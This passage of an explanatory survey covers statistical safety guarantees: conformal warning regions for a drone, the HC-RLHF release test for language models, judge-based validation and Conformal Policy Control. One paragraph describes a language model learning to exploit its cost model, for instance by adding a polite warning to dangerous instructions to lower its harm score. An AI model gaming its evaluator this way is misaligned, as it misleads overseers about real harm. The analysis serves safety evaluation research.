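$$1-\varepsilon-\frac{N}{N+1}\,(2d-d^2).$$

The paper prints this theorem's inequality backwards, but the proof gives a lower limit. With 25 failures and $d=0.1$, a permitted miss rate of 5% could become 23%.

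To test this, Feldman and colleagues changed how often the drone started in each half of the room, and so which pillars it tended to hit. When all the recorded failures came from the first half, the miss rate rose steeply as more test flights started in the second. When about six of the 25 failures came from the second half, the miss rate stayed near 5% for every mixture of test flights, even though the formula's upper limit was 95% when all of them started there. Including each kind of failure in the data seems to matter much more than getting the proportions right.

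Changes in the room can also cause failures that the data don't cover. If the system uses positions in the room and someone moves a table, it will keep warning about the old location and may miss the new one. Feldman and colleagues assume that the unsafe states never change and list this as a limitation. They suggest describing obstacles relative to the drone, so that the drone could learn to avoid flying under any table.

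Disagreement between labellers has a similar effect. Feldman and colleagues suggest building a separate region from each person's labels and checking how many of the other person's failures each region contains. If both contain about the expected share, the two sets of labels can be combined. Otherwise the system can raise an alarm in either region, which satisfies both people but increases the number of alarms.

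### Avoiding the flagged region

A developer would probably want the drone to avoid the flagged states as well as warn about them. The obvious method, treating the region as an obstacle, would give the system a 100% miss rate if it kept the drone out entirely, because every remaining failure would happen outside the region, where the system raises no alarm.

Feldman and colleagues tried this and three other changes to the policy, using 25 recorded failures and a permitted miss rate of 0.1. They tested each changed policy on 50 flights.

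| Policy | Flights with a collision |
|---|---|
| Original | 52% |
| Flagged region as an obstacle | 32% |
| Penalty for entering the region | 30% |
| Switch to minimising a learned estimate of risk | 50% |
| Switch to a backup that follows past safe flights | 14% |

With the first two changes, the drone often curved away from the obstacles but then hit their corners. The learned risk estimate had almost no effect, perhaps because it was unreliable in states unlike the recorded ones. The method this estimate came from had used several hundred failures.

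With the backup, the drone follows its original policy until its plan enters the flagged region. It then steers towards the nearest recorded safe flight that stayed out of the region, avoiding the region on the way. It returns to the original policy once it is close to that flight and the predicted danger has passed, or after a time limit.

Only part of the guarantee still holds after this change. Until the first alarm, the drone flies exactly as it did when the person labelled it, so the share of flights that crash without an alarm is still at most $\varepsilon\beta$, or 5.2% here. This requires the next step in each plan to match where the drone actually goes. Nothing limits the crashes that happen after an alarm, when the backup has taken over. The limit on the miss rate no longer holds either. If the backup worked perfectly, the only remaining crashes would be those without an alarm,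 so the miss rate would be 100% even though the drone had become much safer.

Feldman and colleagues therefore treat 5.2% as a rule of thumb for the total crash rate, assuming that the backup rarely fails. In the 50 flights above, the rate was 14%, nearly three times as high. That may reflect an unlucky dataset, because in a larger test of 500 flights at each of ten permitted miss rates, the crash rate was close to the rule of thumb. A developer who changes the policy would still need to measure the new crash rate directly. Conformal methods that regulate a policy, rather than only monitor it, face the same shift.

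Feldman and colleagues' last experiment used a real drone. One of the researchers first watched 100 simulated flights in a copy of the test room and stopped 52, because the drone flew too close to the table or tried to go under it, went through a ladder, or passed too near a gate. A target of 5% unsafe flights allowed a miss rate of 0.096. The real drone then made 30 flights, five on each of six routes. It passed higher over the table, went around the ladder and no longer got stuck near the gate. On some routes the plan never entered the flagged region, so the original policy flew the whole way. In one flight the p-value rose sharply as the drone headed for the middle of the ladder, but the drone then moved aside.

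These flights show that a region learned from simulated flights can guide a real drone, but there are too few of them to confirm the 5% target. Even if a person had judged all 30 safe, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be 9.5%. That calculation also treats the flights as independent samples, although the drone flew each route five times. Feldman and colleagues compared these real flights with simulated flights of the original policy, so some of the difference may come from the simulator.

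## A statistical test before a language model is released

A language model needs a new safety check after training because its responses differ from the ones people judged. HC-RLHF (High-Confidence Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback), which Chittepu and colleagues released in June 2025, tests the trained model on prompts not used in its training. If the test doesn't show with enough confidence that the model meets a safety limit, the algorithm returns "no solution found" instead of a model.

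### The Seldonian framework

HC-RLHF is an example of a Seldonian algorithm, a type that Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Ordinary machine learning looks for the model that scores best on some objective. A Seldonian algorithm $a$ must also satisfy

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

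Here $D$ is the data, $a(D)$ is the model the algorithm produces from it, and $g$ measures undesirable behaviour, with values above zero meaning too much of it. The user chooses $g$ and the acceptable failure probability $\delta$. The algorithm's designer must ensure that the condition holds, so the user doesn't need to know how to balance a penalty against the main objective.

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. A policy set the insulin dose before each meal, and $g$ measured whether a new policy made dangerously low blood sugar more common than it was under the old one. Over 200 trials, a standard algorithm often returned policies that made it more common, even though the algorithm's reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never returned such a policy, and three to six months of data were enough for it to improve the treatment.

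The simulator recorded low blood sugar directly. HC-RLHF has no direct measurement of harm, so its $g$ is the average output of a learned cost model minus a threshold $\tau$.

### Training with a margin, then testing

HC-RLHF first splits its prompts into a training set and a test set. On the training set it produces a candidate model that is as helpful as possible, according to a reward model, under the constraint

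$$\bar C+K S\le\tau ,$$

where $\bar C$ and $S$ are the mean and standard deviation of the learned costs of the model's responses. Safe RLHF limits only the mean. The extra term makes the constraint deliberately pessimistic. Training adjusts the model over and over to do well on the training prompts, so its average cost there tends to be lower than on new ones, and a candidate that only just met the limit in training would probably fail the test.

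The size of the margin depends on the number of responses in a training batch, $B$, and in the test, $m$:

$$K=4\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,B-1}}{\sqrt B}+2\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,m-1}}{\sqrt m}.$$

The $t$ values come from Student's t distribution and are about 1.3 at 90% confidence. Chittepu and colleagues chose the factors 4 and 2 by experiment. If $B$ counts all 128 responses that their four processors handled at once, and the test has 4,000 prompts, $K$ is about 0.50. During training, the average cost then has to be half a standard deviation below the threshold, while a margin of 0.02 standard deviations is enough to pass the test.

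The margin also makes training give more weight to responses with higher costs. With $K$ at 0.5, a small rise in the cost of a response one standard deviation above the average adds 1.5 times as much to the penalty as the same rise for an average response. For a response one standard deviation below the average, it adds half as much. This makes it harder for very safe responses to offset harmful ones, but they still can. If half of a model's responses have a cost of -10 and half have a cost of 3, the mean is -3.5 and half the standard deviation is 3.25. The sum is -0.25, so the model meets a threshold of 0 although half of its responses are harmful.

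After training, the candidate answers the test prompts and the cost model scores the answers. With a threshold of 0, HC-RLHF returns the candidate only if

$$U=\bar C+t_{1-\delta,m-1}\,\frac{S}{\sqrt m}\ \le\ 0 .$$

$U$ is an upper confidence bound, an estimate of the mean cost plus an allowance for sampling error. Suppose the test responses have a mean cost of -0.10 and a standard deviation of 1. At 95% confidence, the allowance is 0.05 with 1,000 prompts, so the bound is -0.05 and the model passes. With 100 prompts, the allowance is 0.17 and the bound is 0.07, so the algorithm returns "no solution found". The model may be just as safe in the second case, but 100 prompts are too few to establish that at 95% confidence.

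For any nonzero threshold $\tau$, one has to subtract $\tau$ from each cost before calculating the bound. The printed algorithm omits this step, so it matches the theorem only when $\tau$ is 0.

### The t-test and Hoeffding's inequality

This test is a form of Student's t-test, which treats the average of the test costs as normally distributed. This approximation is usually good for large samples, but it can fail badly when a few responses account for most of the harm. Suppose one response in 500 has a cost of 10 and all the others have a cost of -0.01. The true average is 0.01, which is over the limit. In a test with 500 prompts, there is a 37% chance that no costly response appears. The sample then has a mean of -0.01 and no spread, so the model passes, even though the test should approve it at most 5% of the time.

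A common rule of thumb is that the t-test needs more than 30 samples, but *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2021) gives an example with a heavy-tailed distribution in which the average of 80 samples is still visibly skewed. For right-or-wrong test questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated confidence intervals based on the normal approximation. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true success rate only 92.5% of the time. The intervals also had zero width when a model got every question right, as in the example above. Bowyer and colleagues consider the approximation adequate for thousands of questions, so the 4,000 test prompts in HC-RLHF are probably enough for common harms. But a harm that occurs in one response in 4,000 would still have a 37% chance of not appearing in the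 test.

Chittepu and colleagues offer Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative. It makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but every cost must lie between two known limits, $a$ and $b$. The upper bound is

$$U_{\text{H}}=\bar C+(b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}} .$$

The allowance in Hoeffding's test depends on the full range of possible costs instead of their measured spread, so the test requires many more prompts. With a mean of -0.10, a standard deviation of 1 and costs between -10 and 10, a model needs about 270 prompts to pass the t-test at 95% confidence and about 60,000 to pass Hoeffding's. Phan and colleagues describe tighter bounds that are also valid for any distribution between known limits. One of them, by Maurer and Pontil, also uses the measured spread and would require about 3,300 prompts here.

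A cost model's output has no limits, so a developer would have to cap it. If the cap is 10, a response with a score of 50 counts as 10, and the guarantee covers only the capped cost. A classifier that gives the probability of harm, such as the one Pandit and colleagues use, only produces values between 0 and 1. But Hoeffding's inequality requires far more samples than necessary when probabilities are small. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.052% of responses are harmful, it requires at least 5.5 million responses, even if none is harmful. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) reports that a test based on the Chernoff bound needed fewer than 10,000 samples for this failure rate.

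### What the theorem promises

The theorem states that the probability that HC-RLHF returns a model whose average learned cost is above the threshold is at most $\delta$. With the t-test, this bound holds exactly only if the average of the test costs is normally distributed.

This probability describes the whole procedure and differs from the chance that a model is unsafe once it has passed. Suppose a poor training method always produces candidates slightly over the limit. With $\delta=0.1$, up to 10% of them would pass. Every model the procedure returned would be unsafe, but the guarantee would still hold because the procedure would return nothing at least 90% of the time.

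A developer whose model fails can train another one and test again. If each of ten unsafe candidates has a 10% chance of passing on fresh prompts, the chance that at least one passes is 65%. To keep that chance to at most 10%, a developer who plans up to ten attempts could set $\delta$ to 0.01 for each. Reusing the same test prompts is a further problem, because the developer may start choosing models that happen to do well on them.

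The guarantee also requires that users send prompts like those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail as language changes or as people rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection. They also define "no solution found" as safe and suggest that a developer might then go back to the base model. That is safe only if the base model is safe, and HC-RLHF doesn't test the base model.

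### From the cost model's score to real harm

The theorem holds for the cost model's scores whether or not they match human judgements. Chittepu and colleagues trained the cost model only on comparisons of harmfulness, which do not determine where zero falls on its scale. Subtracting a constant from every cost could therefore turn a fail into a pass, and the theorem would still hold.

Chittepu and colleagues took the threshold of 0 from Safe RLHF, where safety labels were used to make 0 the boundary between harmless and harmful responses. They describe the label terms in that method's loss as artificially inflating the costs of harmful responses and lowering those of harmless ones. They drop these terms but still count a response as harmful in their graphs if its cost is above 0. They also tried thresholds from -4 to -12, but report no labels to show which value separates safe responses from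 harmful ones.

Even with its zero in the right place, the cost model would still misjudge some individual responses, and training tends to exploit such errors. Suppose the language model learns that adding a polite warning to dangerous instructions lowers their cost score. It will add the same warning on the test prompts, and the cost model will make the same mistake again. New prompts can show whether a candidate has been fitted too closely to the training prompts, but detecting that it has learned to exploit the cost model requires a different judge.

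People could label a sample of the candidate's responses instead. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, combine a small set of human labels with a large set of labels from an automatic judge, which could be a cost model with a cut-off. They use the human labels to estimate the judge's miss rate and false alarm rate. If $R$ is the true share of harmful responses, the judge will flag a share of

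$$(1-\text{miss rate})\,R+\text{false alarm rate}\,(1-R).$$

For example, a judge with a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 5% would flag 9.25% of the responses from a model that is harmful exactly 5% of the time. To show that a model's harmful rate is below 5%, the share flagged has to be below 9.25% by a margin that covers sampling error in both the judge's labels and the human ones. With 10,000 automatic labels and 1,000 human labels, 40 of which are "harmful", the judge would have to flag less than 8.0% of responses at 95% confidence, which corresponds to a true harmful rate of about 3.5%.

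Most of the margin comes from uncertainty about the false alarm rate, and more automatic labels don't reduce that uncertainty. So when harm is rare, even a fairly accurate judge may be useless. Feng and colleagues derive a condition under which a judge helps. If the limit is 5% and the true rate is 3%, the judge in the example fails this condition, and a test on the human labels alone would be more likely to approve the model. A judge with a false alarm rate of 1% would meet the condition.

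Their experiments, which included responses from the Safe RLHF data, broadly agreed with the theory. They warn that the method may be inaccurate for very rare failures and that it doesn't yet handle disagreement among human labellers, which matters here because the Safe RLHF labellers disagreed on about a third of safety judgements. But the result would at least be about how often people consider the responses harmful.

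### Experiments on three small models

Chittepu and colleagues trained three language models: Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B. To measure the failure rate, they ran the whole procedure 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, with 1,000 training examples, a threshold of 0 and $\delta=0.1$. All 30 candidates passed the test, and none exceeded the threshold on a large set of further responses.

With no failures in 30 trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 9.5%, just within the promised 10%. But the margin in training had already made every candidate safe by the cost model's standard, so these trials provide no evidence about how well the test catches unsafe candidates.

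In another experiment, Chittepu and colleagues trained LLaMA3.2-3B on 72,000 examples with HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF, running each method once at each of five thresholds. HC-RLHF met all five. Safe RLHF met the thresholds of 0, -4 and -7 but missed -9 and -12, as one might expect of a method without a margin. The researchers note that one trial per threshold is too few to estimate a failure rate.

They then compared responses from HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF on 100 new prompts. The judge was another language model, GPT-4o mini.

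| Model | Question | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.2-3B | Helpfulness | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | Harmlessness | 46 | 25 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Helpfulness | 57 | 14 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Harmlessness | 49 | 18 | 33 |

The differences in helpfulness are too large to be explained by the chance selection of prompts. The differences in harmlessness are less certain, because gaps at least this large would occur about 6% of the time for LLaMA3.2-3B and 10% for Qwen2.5-3B if the two methods were equally harmless. On a separate set of prompts about topics such as crime and privacy, HC-RLHF also won more often than it lost, by 28% to 17% for LLaMA3.2-3B and 35% to 20% for Qwen2.5-3B, with ties in the rest.

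The version of Safe RLHF in these comparisons used the same cost model as HC-RLHF, without the label terms, so the original method might have done better. Surprisingly, a stricter safety constraint produced more helpful responses. The training algorithm may be part of the reason, since HC-RLHF used a variant of REINFORCE, while the original Safe RLHF used PPO.

The other evaluations scored responses with the reward and cost models used in training. By these scores, 97% to 99% of HC-RLHF's responses were safe. When both methods gave a safe response, HC-RLHF's was scored as more helpful 70% of the time for LLaMA3.2-3B and 92% for Qwen2.5-3B. The GPT-4o mini results are better evidence, because a language model can score well on these other evaluations by exploiting errors in the reward and cost models it was trained with. The paper reports no human evaluation.

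### Regulating a model instead of rejecting it

When a model fails the test in HC-RLHF, the developer has nothing to release. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) instead limits how far the new model can depart from an older one known to be safe enough. The method works on a model somebody else has trained and doesn't change its weights.

Let $\pi_0$ be the safe policy and $\pi$ the new one. The regulated policy chooses response $y$ to prompt $x$ with a probability proportional to

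$$\min\big(\pi(y\mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\big).$$

The number $\beta$ caps the probability of responses that are much more common under the new policy than under the safe one. Suppose there are three possible responses and only the third is harmful. The safe policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the new policy gives them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. With $\beta=2$, we take the smaller of the new probability and twice the safe probability for each response, which gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. These add up to 0.5, so we divide each by 0.5 to get final probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4.

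| $\beta$ | Probability of the harmful response |
|---|---|
| 0.2 (same as the safe policy) | 10% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 40% |
| 7 (same as the new policy) | 70% |

If the developer accepts a risk of 30%, the best value of $\beta$ is about 1.3. To apply the policy, the developer can draw responses from the new model and reject some at random. With $\beta=2$, the developer would always keep the first two responses but keep the third only 29% of the time. Half of all draws would be rejected, so each answer would take two attempts on average.

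In practice, the developer doesn't know the risk at each value of $\beta$ and must estimate it from labelled responses of the safe policy. Each response is weighted by the ratio of its probability under the regulated policy to its probability under the safe policy. At $\beta=2$, the harmful response is four times as likely under the regulated policy, so each recorded case counts four times. As in other conformal methods, the calculation also includes a hypothetical new response with the worst possible loss. The developer starts with the smallest $\beta$ and increases it until the estimated risk exceeds the limit.

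This avoids a problem with the drone's warning system, whose guarantee weakened once the drone began to avoid the flagged states. Prinster and colleagues can correct for the change in behaviour because the program can compute the probability of each response under both policies. The correction requires that the prompts keep coming from the same source. That is plausible for single questions to a chatbot, but not for a drone, whose actions determine which states it reaches next.

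If $\alpha$ is the accepted risk and each loss lies between 0 and $B$, the theorem guarantees

$$\text{expected loss}\ \le\ \alpha+\max(\alpha,B-\alpha)\,\epsilon .$$

Here $\epsilon$ measures the relative change in $\beta$ if one labelled response were replaced. With $\alpha=0.2$, $B=1$ and $\epsilon=0.05$, the expected loss is at most 0.24. The theorem assumes that the starting policy's true risk is at most $\alpha$ and that the program calculates the weights exactly. Exact weights take too long to compute, so the experiments used approximations.

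The two methods also give different guarantees. HC-RLHF caps the probability of returning a model that exceeds the safety limit. Conformal Policy Control caps the average loss over all the sets of labelled responses that might have been collected, so an unlucky set can produce a policy with a higher risk. Prinster and colleagues point out that neither guarantee is always stronger. Both depend on the quality of the safety judgements, and if Conformal Policy Control took its loss from a poorly calibrated cost model, it would have the same problem as HC-RLHF.

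The experiment closest to chatbot safety tested a related method on medical answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo. The method removes claims below a confidence cut-off from finished answers, without changing the policy, and must limit the share of false claims among those that remain. Raising the cut-off can increase this share. If two of ten claims are false and the method removes a true one, the share rises from 20% to 22%. Earlier conformal methods assumed that a stricter setting never increases the loss, so they couldn't directly guarantee this limit. The new method kept the share of false claims at or below each target and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives.

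Prinster and colleagues tested policy control on choosing training data for prediction models, solving a mathematical optimisation problem, and designing artificial sequences that imitate problems in biology. When choosing training data, it kept violations at the target of 20% on three datasets, and the resulting predictions were sometimes more accurate than without the limit.

The sequence experiment used a language model with 14 million parameters. Without control, over 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules for a valid sequence. The method held this share near the chosen limit. Limits above 60% led to slightly better designs than no control, probably because the program wasted fewer attempts on invalid sequences. An invalid sequence in this experiment only wastes an attempt. A developer of a medical chatbot would need a far lower limit and a starting model that already meets it.
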